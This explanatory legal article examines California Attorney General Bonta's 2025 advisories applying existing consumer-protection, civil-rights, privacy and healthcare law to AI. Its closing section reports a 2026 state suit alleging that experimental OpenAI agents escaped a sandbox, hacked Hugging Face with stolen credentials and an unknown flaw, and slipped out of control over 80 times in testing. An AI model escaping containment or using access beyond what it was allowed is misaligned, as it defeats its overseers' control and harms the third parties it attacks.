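# California Attorney General Bonta's January 2025 advisories on existing law and AI

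## What did the advisories say, and what legal force do they have?

On January 13, 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two legal advisories on artificial intelligence (AI), one general and one on healthcare. His office later said they were for consumers, who have rights to protect, and for companies and healthcare organizations, which have legal duties when they build, sell or use AI. *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes Bonta as saying that California "is not the wild west." The advisories' message to both audiences is that the state's consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy laws already apply to AI.

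Most of the laws the advisories cite are generally applicable, meaning they cover conduct whether or not AI is involved. The general advisory also lists several AI-specific statutes, laws written for AI systems, their developers or their users, that had just taken effect. Both kinds of state law are exposed to federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

The Attorney General is California's chief law officer, an elected official who can investigate companies and sue them in the name of the people of the state. A legal advisory is a public statement of how the Attorney General interprets the law. It creates no new rules and does not bind courts. A judge hearing a case about a biased model would look to the statutes and precedents, and could give the advisory as much weight as its reasoning deserved. An advisory is also not a regulation. California agencies must generally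 publish a draft and take public comment before making binding rules, and an advisory does not go through that process.

An advisory can show companies where the Attorney General may sue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *California AG Issues AI Advisories*, treated the documents as a guide to enforcement priorities and thought they mattered more because federal agencies might be pulling back. An advisory could also matter in a lawsuit. When California judges set civil penalties for unfair business practices, they may consider how willful the misconduct was, and defendants sometimes argue that they had no fair notice that their conduct was punishable. A company that continued a practice after the Attorney General had publicly called it potentially unlawful would have a harder time arguing that it lacked notice or didn't act willfully. This is an inference from how penalty cases work, since no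 statute gives an advisory that effect.

### Earlier guidance

Federal agencies had already taken this approach. In April 2023, the Federal Trade Commission and three other federal bodies warned in a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems that existing laws apply to AI and that they intended to enforce them. WilmerHale told its readers that the California advisories would seem familiar for this reason.

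Several states had issued similar guidance before California. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell issued an advisory in April 2024 on how the state's consumer protection, civil rights and data privacy laws apply to AI. Oregon's Attorney General, Ellen Rosenblum, followed that December, and New Jersey's, Matt Platkin, issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination only days before Bonta. The law firm Orrick discussed the New Jersey and California documents in *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025). It expected state attorneys general to use their existing consumer protection powers to fill the gap as the Trump administration rolled back the Biden administration's AI framework. WilmerHale pointed to Republican-led Texas, whose Attorney General had recently settled with a healthcare AI company over claims the office considered misleading.

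### The general advisory, law by law

The argument relies mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (Business and Professions Code, starting at section 17200). The state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that any customer relied on the deception or lost money because of it. *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, lists several AI examples given by Bonta's office, including deepfakes, chatbots and voice clones that deceive people, the use of someone's voice or likeness without consent, and failure to disclose that AI produced a piece of media.

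A practice can be unfair even if nobody is deceived. The advisory's examples of unfair practices are much looser: using AI when its "negative impacts" outweigh its utility, or in a way that offends public policy or causes substantial injury.

The word "unlawful" works differently. Under what lawyers call borrowing, a breach of almost any other law is also a UCL violation. The other law may be federal or another state's, as WilmerHale notes. In 1976, for example, the Riverside County District Attorney sued a mobile home park for alleged breaches of the Mobilehome Parks Act and pleaded that the same conduct was also unfair competition. The case later went to the California Supreme Court. Borrowing lets the state seek the UCL's civil penalties and injunctions for breaches of statutes whose own remedies may be weak or slow.

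A rule known as the safe harbor limits borrowing. If the legislature has permitted certain conduct, or has considered it and decided that it should not be grounds for a lawsuit, a plaintiff cannot sue over it under the UCL. The California Court of Appeal restated the rule in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, but left open whether the safe harbor covers all three kinds of UCL claim.

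Like the UCL, the False Advertising Law applies to AI. It forbids untrue or misleading statements that the speaker knows, or would know by taking reasonable care, to be false. Bonta's office says that overselling AI products could violate this law, for example by claiming that a system performs better than a human or is free from bias, or by misstating how much human involvement there is.

On competition law, Bonta's office warns about AI systems that set prices and about dominant AI companies that act to keep rivals out. Pricing software poses a familiar antitrust problem because the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute, targets combinations among businesses, and competitors who all take price recommendations from the same software may never have spoken to each other.

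The advisory also covers two civil rights statutes. The Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses to serve people equally, and the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) bans discrimination in jobs and housing. The concern is model decisions that disadvantage people by race, sex, religion, disability or another protected characteristic. McDermott Will & Schulte summarize the advisory as covering disproportionate effects under both statutes, regardless of intent. Disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule or tool that is neutral on its face is called disparate impact. FEHA's housing provisions expressly allow disparate impact claims, but the California Supreme Court has generally required proof of intentional discrimination under the Unruh Act since *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), a case about a landlord's minimum-income rule. Unintentionally skewed results from a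 model are therefore much easier to challenge under FEHA.

Bonta's office treats the right to privacy in California's constitution as the foundation for the privacy statutes that apply to data used in AI. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a company that feeds personal information into an AI system must be open about it, honor people's rights over their data, and limit its processing to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate." Bonta's office says a company may violate the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's wiretapping law, by training AI on private communications that it recorded or listened in on, or by using a system to examine voiceprints without consent to judge whether a speaker is telling the truth. McDermott Will & Schulte expected this part to cause trouble because private plaintiffs were already bringing many wiretapping suits over website tracking and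 seeking $5,000 per violation.

The advisory also covers election deepfakes and undeclared bots used to try to influence votes. It says that tort law, criminal law and public nuisance law also apply to AI. A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community, and a court can order the responsible party to end it. According to Bonta's office, the involvement of AI "is not a defense to liability" in any of these areas.

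Bonta's office states that businesses may be liable for supplying AI products when they know, or should have known, that customers will use them to break the law. This is probably the most consequential sentence for AI developers. The office cites *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California Court of Appeal decision. Bill Toomey ran a company that sold coupon books for Reno casinos using sales pitches that left out important restrictions. He also supplied coupons to independent distributors who sold them the same way, and the court found him responsible for their sales as well as his own.

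*Toomey* supports a narrower rule than the advisory states. The court required participation in the unlawful practice, either directly or by aiding and abetting, and it quoted an earlier decision that imposed liability on anyone who "knowingly aids and abets fraud or furnishes the means for its accomplishment." Toomey had done far more than supply a product. He discussed the pitches with the distributors, collected receipts from their sales and decided how to respond to complaints. The phrase "should be known" appears in the opinion in a quotation from the False Advertising Law, where it refers to whether speakers should know that their own statements are false. A developer who carelessly failed to foresee a customer's misuse could fairly argue that *Toomey* does not apply.

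### A worked example: tenant screening

Suppose a vendor sells 40 landlords a model that scores rental applicants, and advertises it as free of bias. Over a year, the model scores 10,000 people. It rejects 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants in one protected group (50%) and 2,000 of the other 8,000 (25%), a difference nobody intended.

The landlords are the simplest case. They made the housing decisions, and under FEHA they are liable for a practice with a discriminatory effect unless they can show, broadly, that it is necessary to their business and that no less discriminatory alternative would serve. Having followed the software's recommendation does not help them. Each FEHA violation is also an unlawful business practice under the UCL, which borrows violations of other laws. The Unruh Act probably adds little, because nobody meant to discriminate.

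If the vendor's claim about bias was false, and a careful company would have discovered this by testing, the vendor has violated the False Advertising Law and therefore the UCL. This holds even though the claim went to landlords rather than tenants, since many of the deceptive statements in the Johnson & Johnson case were addressed to doctors. The rejection notices may also be a problem. Laws such as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act require explanations for some adverse decisions, and McDermott Will & Schulte report the Attorney General's concern that AI developers will have difficulty providing them.

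It is less clear whether the vendor is also liable for the discrimination itself. The closest authority is the California Supreme Court's *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023). U.S. Healthworks carried out medical screenings for employers, and job applicants alleged that it had asked them about matters irrelevant to the work, such as HIV, mental illness and menstrual periods. The court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under FEHA if it has at least five employees and carries out FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf. The court reasoned in part that such a business tends to do one narrow task for many clients, can afford lawyers to check its methods, and can bargain with its clients over who pays if something goes wrong. This reasoning fits software vendors well.

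But the court was interpreting FEHA's definition of "employer," whose wording dates from a 1959 employment statute. The state's housing discrimination rules came from a different act, and the legislature only combined the two in 1980. *Raines* would apply directly if our vendor screened job applicants, but for tenants it is an analogy, and the state might have a stronger case under FEHA's separate ban on aiding or abetting housing discrimination. The court also declined to decide the significance of an employer's control over its agent, as its *Supreme Court Minutes* (2023) record. That question matters for AI because a landlord who buys a model usually has little control over how it scores people.

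Section 17206 of the California Business and Professions Code sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 for each UCL violation. Only public prosecutors can collect it. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and are mostly limited to restitution and injunctions. How much the vendor could owe in penalties depends on what counts as one violation, which neither the UCL nor the False Advertising Law defines.

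| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum UCL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords who received the false claim | 40 | $100,000 |
| Rejections in the protected group beyond the 25% rate for others | 500 | $1.25 million |
| All rejections in the protected group | 1,000 | $2.5 million |
| All applicants the model scored | 10,000 | $25 million |

The False Advertising Law has its own maximum penalty of $2,500, in section 17536 of the same code. The California Court of Appeal held in *Toomey* that the state can collect under both statutes for the same misleading pitch, so the first row could double to $200,000. In the Attorney General's suits, a court can also order a company to give up its gains, under a provision reproduced on FindLaw.

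Courts decide how to count violations case by case, and they have tended to count by victim. In an early case about door-to-door booksellers, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per customer, rather than one for each of some 25 misrepresentations made to the same customer. The *Toomey* court followed this approach and upheld a finding of 150,000 violations. The third row of the table seems to fit a per-victim approach best, but these cases were all about false statements, and counting the victims of a skewed model is different. The victims are arguably everyone in the group who was turned down, or only the 500 who would have been accepted at the other applicants' rate.

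Courts can limit the total penalty. In a 1979 case about newspaper advertisements, a court rejected counting violations by total circulation because a single newspaper's readership could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute. The $2,500 per violation is also a maximum. The Business and Professions Code directs judges to consider factors such as the misconduct's seriousness and duration and the defendant's assets. Toomey's trial judge imposed $1 per violation, and the judge in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* imposed $1,250. At those rates, the penalties for 1,000 rejected tenants would be $1,000 and $1.25 million.

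Business groups object to this much discretion. In a brief about the mesh case, the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) complained that neither statute gives courts any guidance on counting violations and that the state need not show harm to individual consumers. Both points are accurate, but the state must still prove each violation. An appeals court cut the mesh penalty from about $344 million to $302 million because the Attorney General had no evidence of what sales representatives had said to doctors in thousands of conversations. Prosecutors would have much better evidence from an AI vendor that logs its model's scores.

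### How well the legal reasoning holds up

Much of the advisory is hedged. Practices "may be" unlawful, or are "likely" to deceive. This hedging is appropriate because liability under these statutes depends on facts that Bonta's office could not know in advance. Gizmodo's headline, *California's AG Tells AI Companies Practically Everything They're Doing Might Be Illegal*, is much stronger than anything the office wrote.

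Although it hedges elsewhere, Bonta's office writes that developers and users of AI "must" test, validate and audit their systems, and it cites no statute for that duty. The California State Association of Counties (CSAC) took the language seriously, telling its members that the Attorney General was explicit that businesses are required to understand their AI systems. Yet none of the generally applicable laws in the advisory contains a freestanding duty to audit a model. At most, companies will often need to test their systems to comply with other legal requirements. A vendor that calls its model unbiased without checking has not taken reasonable care over its advertising, and a landlord who wants to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists will need data. The "must" is sound as practical advice, but a company that skipped the audit, made no false claims and caused no unlawful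 harm would not have broken any law that the advisory identifies.

None of the decisions that Bonta's office cites applies an older law to an AI system, either. A court doesn't need an AI precedent to apply false advertising law to an advertisement for AI, because generally applicable laws don't depend on the technology. The lack of precedent matters more for discrimination and supplier liability, where courts have to decide who is responsible for a model's decision. A federal judge in San Francisco had addressed that question in July 2024, allowing a job applicant's discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not find Workday liable.

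Some lawyers thought Bonta was stretching existing law. McDermott Will & Schulte wrote that the advisories demonstrate a "willingness to push the limits of applying existing law to AI." But the advisory, as quoted by WilmerHale, says the legislature deliberately wrote the UCL in sweeping terms to catch "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms of unlawful, unfair, and misleading behavior." *California's Unfair Competition Law*, an article in a journal for the state's competition lawyers, notes that the California Supreme Court has repeatedly read the statute broadly, and quotes the court's observation that it "does not proscribe specific practices."

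Both sides have a point, and which one is stronger depends on the part of the UCL at issue. For deception, the Attorney General's reading requires little extension of existing law, because the test is whether people are likely to be misled, whatever misled them. Borrowing is also secure, but only as far as the borrowed law goes. If the Unruh Act requires intent, so does a UCL claim based on it. McDermott Will & Schulte's description best fits the ban on "unfair" practices. California's appellate courts have disagreed for years about how to test for unfairness in consumer cases, and the advisory's formula, which weighs an AI system's harms against its usefulness, resembles only one of the tests they have used.

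## What does existing law require of AI in healthcare?

Bonta's office needs the UCL's vague ban on "unfair" practices less in healthcare, because medicine already has many detailed rules that the office can enforce through the UCL. Its second advisory, the California Attorney General's Office's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* (2025), is for healthcare providers, insurers, vendors and investors. The most important laws it discusses are *California SB 1120* (2024), which limits how health insurers use AI, and Government Code section 11135, which bans discrimination in programs that receive state support.

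The advisory lists five uses of AI that "may be unlawful" but doesn't match them to particular laws. The table pairs each use with the law that seems to fit it best.

| Use of AI | Closest law | What the state would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Denying insurance claims in a way that overrides doctors' views about necessary treatment | SB 1120 | Software, rather than a licensed person, decided what was medically necessary |
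| Drafting patient notes, messages or medical orders that contain errors or stereotypes | UCL (deception); section 11135 (stereotypes) | The errors were likely to mislead people, or the stereotypes harmed a protected group |
| Using past claims data to decide who gets care, so that patients who had little access before are denied again | Section 11135 | Disproportionate harm to a protected group |
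| Double-booking patients because a model predicts they will miss appointments | Section 11135 | Disproportionate harm to a protected group |
| Weighing the costs and benefits of treatment using stereotypes that undervalue disabled people's lives | Section 11135; disability rights statutes | Patients lost care because of a disability |

The law firm Reed Smith described the office's view of these laws as "expansive." The office wrote that healthcare companies "should" test, validate and audit their AI systems, which is weaker than the "must" in its general advisory.

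### Who can practice medicine

Only a licensed human can practice medicine in California. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), AI may not diagnose or treat patients, or represent itself as a physician. Doctors may use AI, but they must still meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted order with the wrong dose therefore has much the same responsibility for the error as one who wrote the order without AI.

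California also bans corporations and other "artificial legal entities" from practicing medicine, to keep commercial interests out of medical decisions (Business and Professions Code, starting at section 2400). Bonta's office argues that a company may violate this ban if it uses AI to make treatment decisions or to override licensed clinicians' decisions about what a patient needs. The argument seems strongest against a company that owns clinics and makes its doctors follow a model's treatment plans. Such a company would be making the medical decisions through its choice of software, even though its doctors would still sign the orders.

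### Discrimination without intent

Section 11135 covers any healthcare organization that receives state support, including payments from Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. If any part of an organization receives support, the section applies to all of its operations. The section's regulations expressly prohibit disparate impact, while the Unruh Act, in the words of the healthcare advisory, prohibits "arbitrary and intentional discrimination."

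A provider can justify a disparate impact only by showing that the AI system is necessary to achieve a compelling, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose. The evidence can't be hypothetical or speculative. A hospital might not persuade a judge that filling empty appointment slots is a compelling purpose, even though it is a legitimate one.

The best-known evidence of this kind of harm is a 2019 *Science* study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a tool that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for intensive help with complex health needs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) summarized the findings in a letter to the federal health department. The tool used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, even when insured. Sicker Black patients cost about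 as much as healthier White patients, so the tool underestimated their needs and often left them out.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one saw specialists all year and ran up $12,000 in bills, while the other struggled to get appointments and ran up $7,000. A tool that predicts costs will rank the first patient higher, even if it has no data on race. A hospital that used such a tool would have trouble with the section 11135 defense, because it was looking for sick patients and could have found them without predicting their bills.

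The University of California San Francisco found bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. According to Bonta's letter, clinics using the model double-booked marginalized patients and those with few resources more often than others.

Later research has also found bias in language models. In 2025, a team led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, tested leading models on psychiatric cases. Two models omitted medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case included the patient's race, but suggested it when the case did not. Another suggested guardianship for depression when the patient's race was included. Newer models may behave differently. This bias is easier to test for than the bias Obermeyer found, because an investigator can submit the same case twice and change only the patient's race.

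### Patient data and consent

Under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), healthcare organizations need a patient's authorization, with some exceptions, to share or use medical information for any purpose that isn't necessary to provide care. A hospital that runs a patient's scan through a diagnostic model is using the data for care, but it will probably need the patient's permission to give the scan to a vendor to train a commercial product. The CMIA also covers some businesses that aren't healthcare providers in the ordinary sense, such as those that offer apps for managing medical information.

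The law is less clear on whether doctors have to disclose their use of AI to patients. California's informed consent rules require doctors to give patients the information a reasonable person in their position would need to agree to a treatment. Bonta's office asks providers only to "consider whether this applies" to their AI tools, and notes that most Californians are uncomfortable with AI in healthcare. That discomfort may be relevant, but it doesn't establish a legal duty. The Medical Board of California says the Medical Practice Act, the main law on doctors' conduct, does not require a specific notice about AI.

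AB 3030, an AI-specific statute passed in 2024, contains the clearest disclosure rule. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their clinical information, and explain how to reach a human. They are exempt if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *SB 503* (2026).

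### An insurer's model recommends a denial

Suppose a doctor asks a patient's insurer to approve a treatment. The insurer's model classifies the treatment as not medically necessary and flags the request for denial.

Under SB 1120, health insurers may not use software to "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A denial must give the clinical reasons, and the notice to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

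SB 1120 is harder to apply when a human reviewer agrees with the model. The law allows an AI tool to make recommendations, but the tool must not "supplant" a provider's decision-making or rely solely on data about groups of patients. A reviewer who approves hundreds of the model's denials without opening the records hasn't made the decision the statute requires. Proving that a reviewer did this would probably take internal evidence, such as logs of how long each review lasted.

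Even a careful reviewer may miss an AI model's mistakes. In a statement included in the Medical Board of California's analysis, Assemblymember Mia Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they received advice from a systematically biased model.

The clearest rule in the advisory on existing law comes from SB 1120, a new AI-specific statute that built on an older rule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) notes that even before the bill, only licensed professionals could deny care for lack of medical necessity. A court could have applied that rule to software without a new statute. Yet three insurance associations opposed the bill unless its author removed the requirement that a licensed professional give final approval to decisions involving AI, so they evidently expected that requirement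 to change something. SB 1120 also added duties, including periodic reviews of the tool's accuracy and access for state inspectors.

The ban on the corporate practice of medicine is less useful against insurers than SB 1120. An insurer could argue that refusing to pay for a treatment is not a medical decision about whether the patient should have it. California law also expressly allows insurers to review medical necessity through licensed professionals. A corporate practice claim would be hard to sustain if a qualified person actually made the decision. The claim is more plausible if nobody did, but the state would then already have a simpler case under SB 1120.

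Section 11135 adds a way to challenge the model's overall pattern of decisions. The state would need to compare denial rates across groups of patients with similar medical needs, because a single denial is weak evidence of disparate impact. If the model disadvantaged a protected group, the insurer would have to meet the justification test, even if a human had reviewed every denial. Section 11135 could be especially important in Medi-Cal, because Medi-Cal money brings a plan under that section, while SB 1120's AI rules apply to Medi-Cal managed care plans only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals.

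Discrimination law also has to cover cases where a model undervalues disabled patients. A draft of SB 1120, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have barred tools from discriminating by expected length of life, degree of medical dependency or quality of life. The legislature replaced that list with a ban on discrimination "in violation of state or federal law," so a patient or regulator has to identify another statute that the discrimination violates.

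Under SB 1120, the head of the Department of Managed Health Care can impose administrative penalties on health plans, and the Insurance Commissioner has similar powers over insurers. Because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers violations of other laws, Bonta could also sue for UCL penalties over unlawful denials. An insurer that falsely told its members that doctors made every decision could face a separate claim for deception.

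A class action filed in Minnesota in 2023 involves similar facts. The plaintiffs, who represent the estates of people insured by UnitedHealthcare, allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for care too early, and that patients had to pay for necessary care themselves. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, a federal program run through private insurers, so it isn't a direct test of the California laws.

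### The inquiry into hospital algorithms

Bonta had begun investigating healthcare algorithms more than two years before the advisories. On August 31, 2022, he wrote to 30 hospitals and health systems about racial bias in the commercial tools they used. According to Mintz's *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms* (2022), he asked for a list of all tools that contributed to clinical decisions, population health management, operations or payment, and gave them until October 15 to respond. Becker's Hospital Review reported that he offered them confidentiality in return.

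The inquiry was still open in January 2025, when the healthcare advisory said the office "is investigating" possible discrimination. Its main public result appears to be the findings in Bonta's February 2026 letter. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated that information as proprietary. Some had removed race or identifying details from their data, but didn't report checking whether this affected bias.

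The letter does not name any hospital or vendor that broke the law or mention any lawsuit or settlement from the inquiry. The findings still show a practical problem with the Attorney General's position. Section 11135 makes hospitals responsible for their tools' effects, but many lack the information to check those effects or defend their choices in court.

Developers seeking federal certification for health software had to provide "model cards" describing a tool's intended use, training data, known risks and testing. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed dropping the requirement, arguing that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. Bonta objected that hospitals wanted this information and that losing it would make it harder for them to comply with the state laws in his advisory.

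### New healthcare statutes

California has since passed several AI-specific statutes that overlap with the advisory. AB 489, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using terms that falsely imply that a system has a healthcare license. Legislative staff disagreed about how much this changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says the bill "clarifies" that existing bans on false medical titles apply to AI companies. The Assembly privacy committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says those bans explicitly covered only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations as medical providers, which leaves room to argue that they did not cover a chatbot calling itself a nurse.

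Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on September 30, 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 503 addresses the problem hospitals had described to Bonta by requiring developers of AI tools that aid diagnosis or treatment to give healthcare providers documentation on the tools' training data, testing and known risks of bias. Both developers and providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* predicts that providers will welcome the documentation, because developers are generally unwilling to supply it. The bill's duties on providers may be less of a change. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* said of an earlier version that federal law already required providers to look for and mitigate discrimination in these tools.

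The other bill, AB 1979, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a license. This largely repeats what Bonta's office said about licensing in 2025. The bill also requires these facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care.

AB 1979 changes privacy law more clearly by bringing healthcare chatbots under the CMIA. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), this applies only to chatbots whose makers market them as supporting health services to consumers. The new provision doesn't protect someone who describes their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't marketed this way.

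## Can existing law do the work without new AI statutes?

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that existing law covers AI. They disagree about what follows from that.

Some conclude that AI-specific statutes are unnecessary or harmful. In March 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then Governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Youngkin argued that Virginia already had many laws on discrimination, privacy and data use, and that the bill would heavily burden startups without large legal departments.

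Bonta starts from the same premise but treats existing law as a minimum. His general advisory lists older laws along with 12 AI bills passed in 2024, and he now sponsors another AI bill.

Governor Newsom's recent recommendations address a different concern, that general laws mostly work after something has gone wrong. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom wants independent safety testing throughout a model's development. He also wants the state to have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. This is a considerable change for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut those models down.

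### What the new statutes added

Most of the 12 bills in the advisory added to existing law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which no generally applicable law required. AB 1831 extended the law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, because prosecutors had trouble bringing charges when the images showed no real child. But a federal judge struck down one of the new statutes, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content, because it conflicted with federal law.

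In 2025 the legislature turned two of the advisory's claims into statute. One was that AI's involvement is no defense to liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a bill that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the harm. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. AB 316 probably changed little, since a company that builds or runs a machine has never had an obvious right to blame the machine.

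AB 325 made a bigger difference. It amended the Cartwright Act to cover pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. The Act now expressly prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting its recommended price. AB 325 also made Cartwright Act cases easier to plead. Plaintiffs must still plausibly allege an agreement, but they no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. That should help plaintiffs when competitors share pricing software but have never communicated directly.

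Existing law leaves some gaps even when read generously. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, which the legislature sent to Newsom in 2026. The bill would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Under existing law, an employer can generally let software fire people as long as the firings aren't discriminatory and the employer hasn't promised them otherwise.

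### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is the hardest test yet of existing law's reach, because it concerns experiments inside the company rather than a product that harmed a customer.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI doesn't deny that it happened. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that its AI escaped a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and broke in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

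Bonta's office alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The office also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments on models, while assuring the public that it runs these tests under strict control and constant oversight.

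Bonta's office describes further attacks on code databases, public information websites, foreign governments' health databases, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. The office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to.

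OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Other labs having identified the same problem is a weak defense to a charge of deception. It might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, but it also suggests the danger was well known.

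Neither a ruling nor a formal answer from OpenAI had been reported by early December, which is not surprising because defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued over the same attack before Bonta did. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults, according to Boone.

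Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported in September that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. He said in December that the investigation was continuing.

### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

The state's deception claim requires proof that OpenAI's statements about testing were likely to mislead people. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that descriptions of safety research aren't advertising. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, partly because they were factual claims about its own operations that could influence buyers. OpenAI's descriptions of its sandboxes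 look like similar claims.

Many safety promises are vague, which weakens the claim. It is hard to prove that a company lacked "appropriate" safeguards when it never defined the word. A statement that staff monitor every test is much easier to check against the company's logs, so the claim depends heavily on OpenAI's exact wording.

If Bonta argues that the testing was also "unfair," OpenAI can answer that removing safeguards for a test can be sensible, because a developer can't find out what a model is capable of if safeguards make it refuse the task. The state has a stronger argument about how OpenAI ran the test, since it allegedly put unusually dangerous models in a sandbox they could escape and didn't notice when they escaped.

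The state could also try using California's computer crime statute, but its main offenses require a person to act knowingly. Knowledge would be hard to prove because, by Bonta's own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim.

### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court said that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. The state has to show that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance.

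The most useful precedent for Bonta is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). The California Court of Appeal upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards, but only in homes built before 1951, because the evidence didn't connect the companies' promotion of the paint to later homes. The companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes or had inherited the liabilities of companies that did. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), a group of cities and counties lost nuisance and UCL claims against gun makers because they couldn't link the companies' sales practices to guns reaching criminals.

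Causation should be easier to prove against OpenAI than in the paint and gun cases, because those products passed through many other people's hands before they hurt anyone, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself. AB 316 should also prevent the company from blaming the agents' autonomy, although the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff," and the plaintiff here is the people of California rather than Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, which Bonta calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

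The state's harder task is to show an interference with the public's rights. Hugging Face is one company, and it could sue for its own losses. Bonta's office argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. But in *Beck Development v. Southern Pacific* (1996), a dispute over old oil residue under land awaiting development, the California Court of Appeal said that a mere possibility of future injury isn't enough. The 80 losses of control are therefore important evidence because they suggest that escapes were a recurring problem. If OpenAI can prove that its new safeguards work, it could argue that there is no longer a nuisance to end.

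If the state won, a judge would have to decide how isolated a sandbox must be, how closely staff must watch it, and perhaps which experiments are too dangerous to run. The resulting order would amount to a safety standard for frontier AI testing, but it would bind only OpenAI.

### What existing law missed before the attack

The suit is good evidence for the view that existing law is enough. It brought a leading developer's internal experiments before a court under two laws that don't mention AI, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

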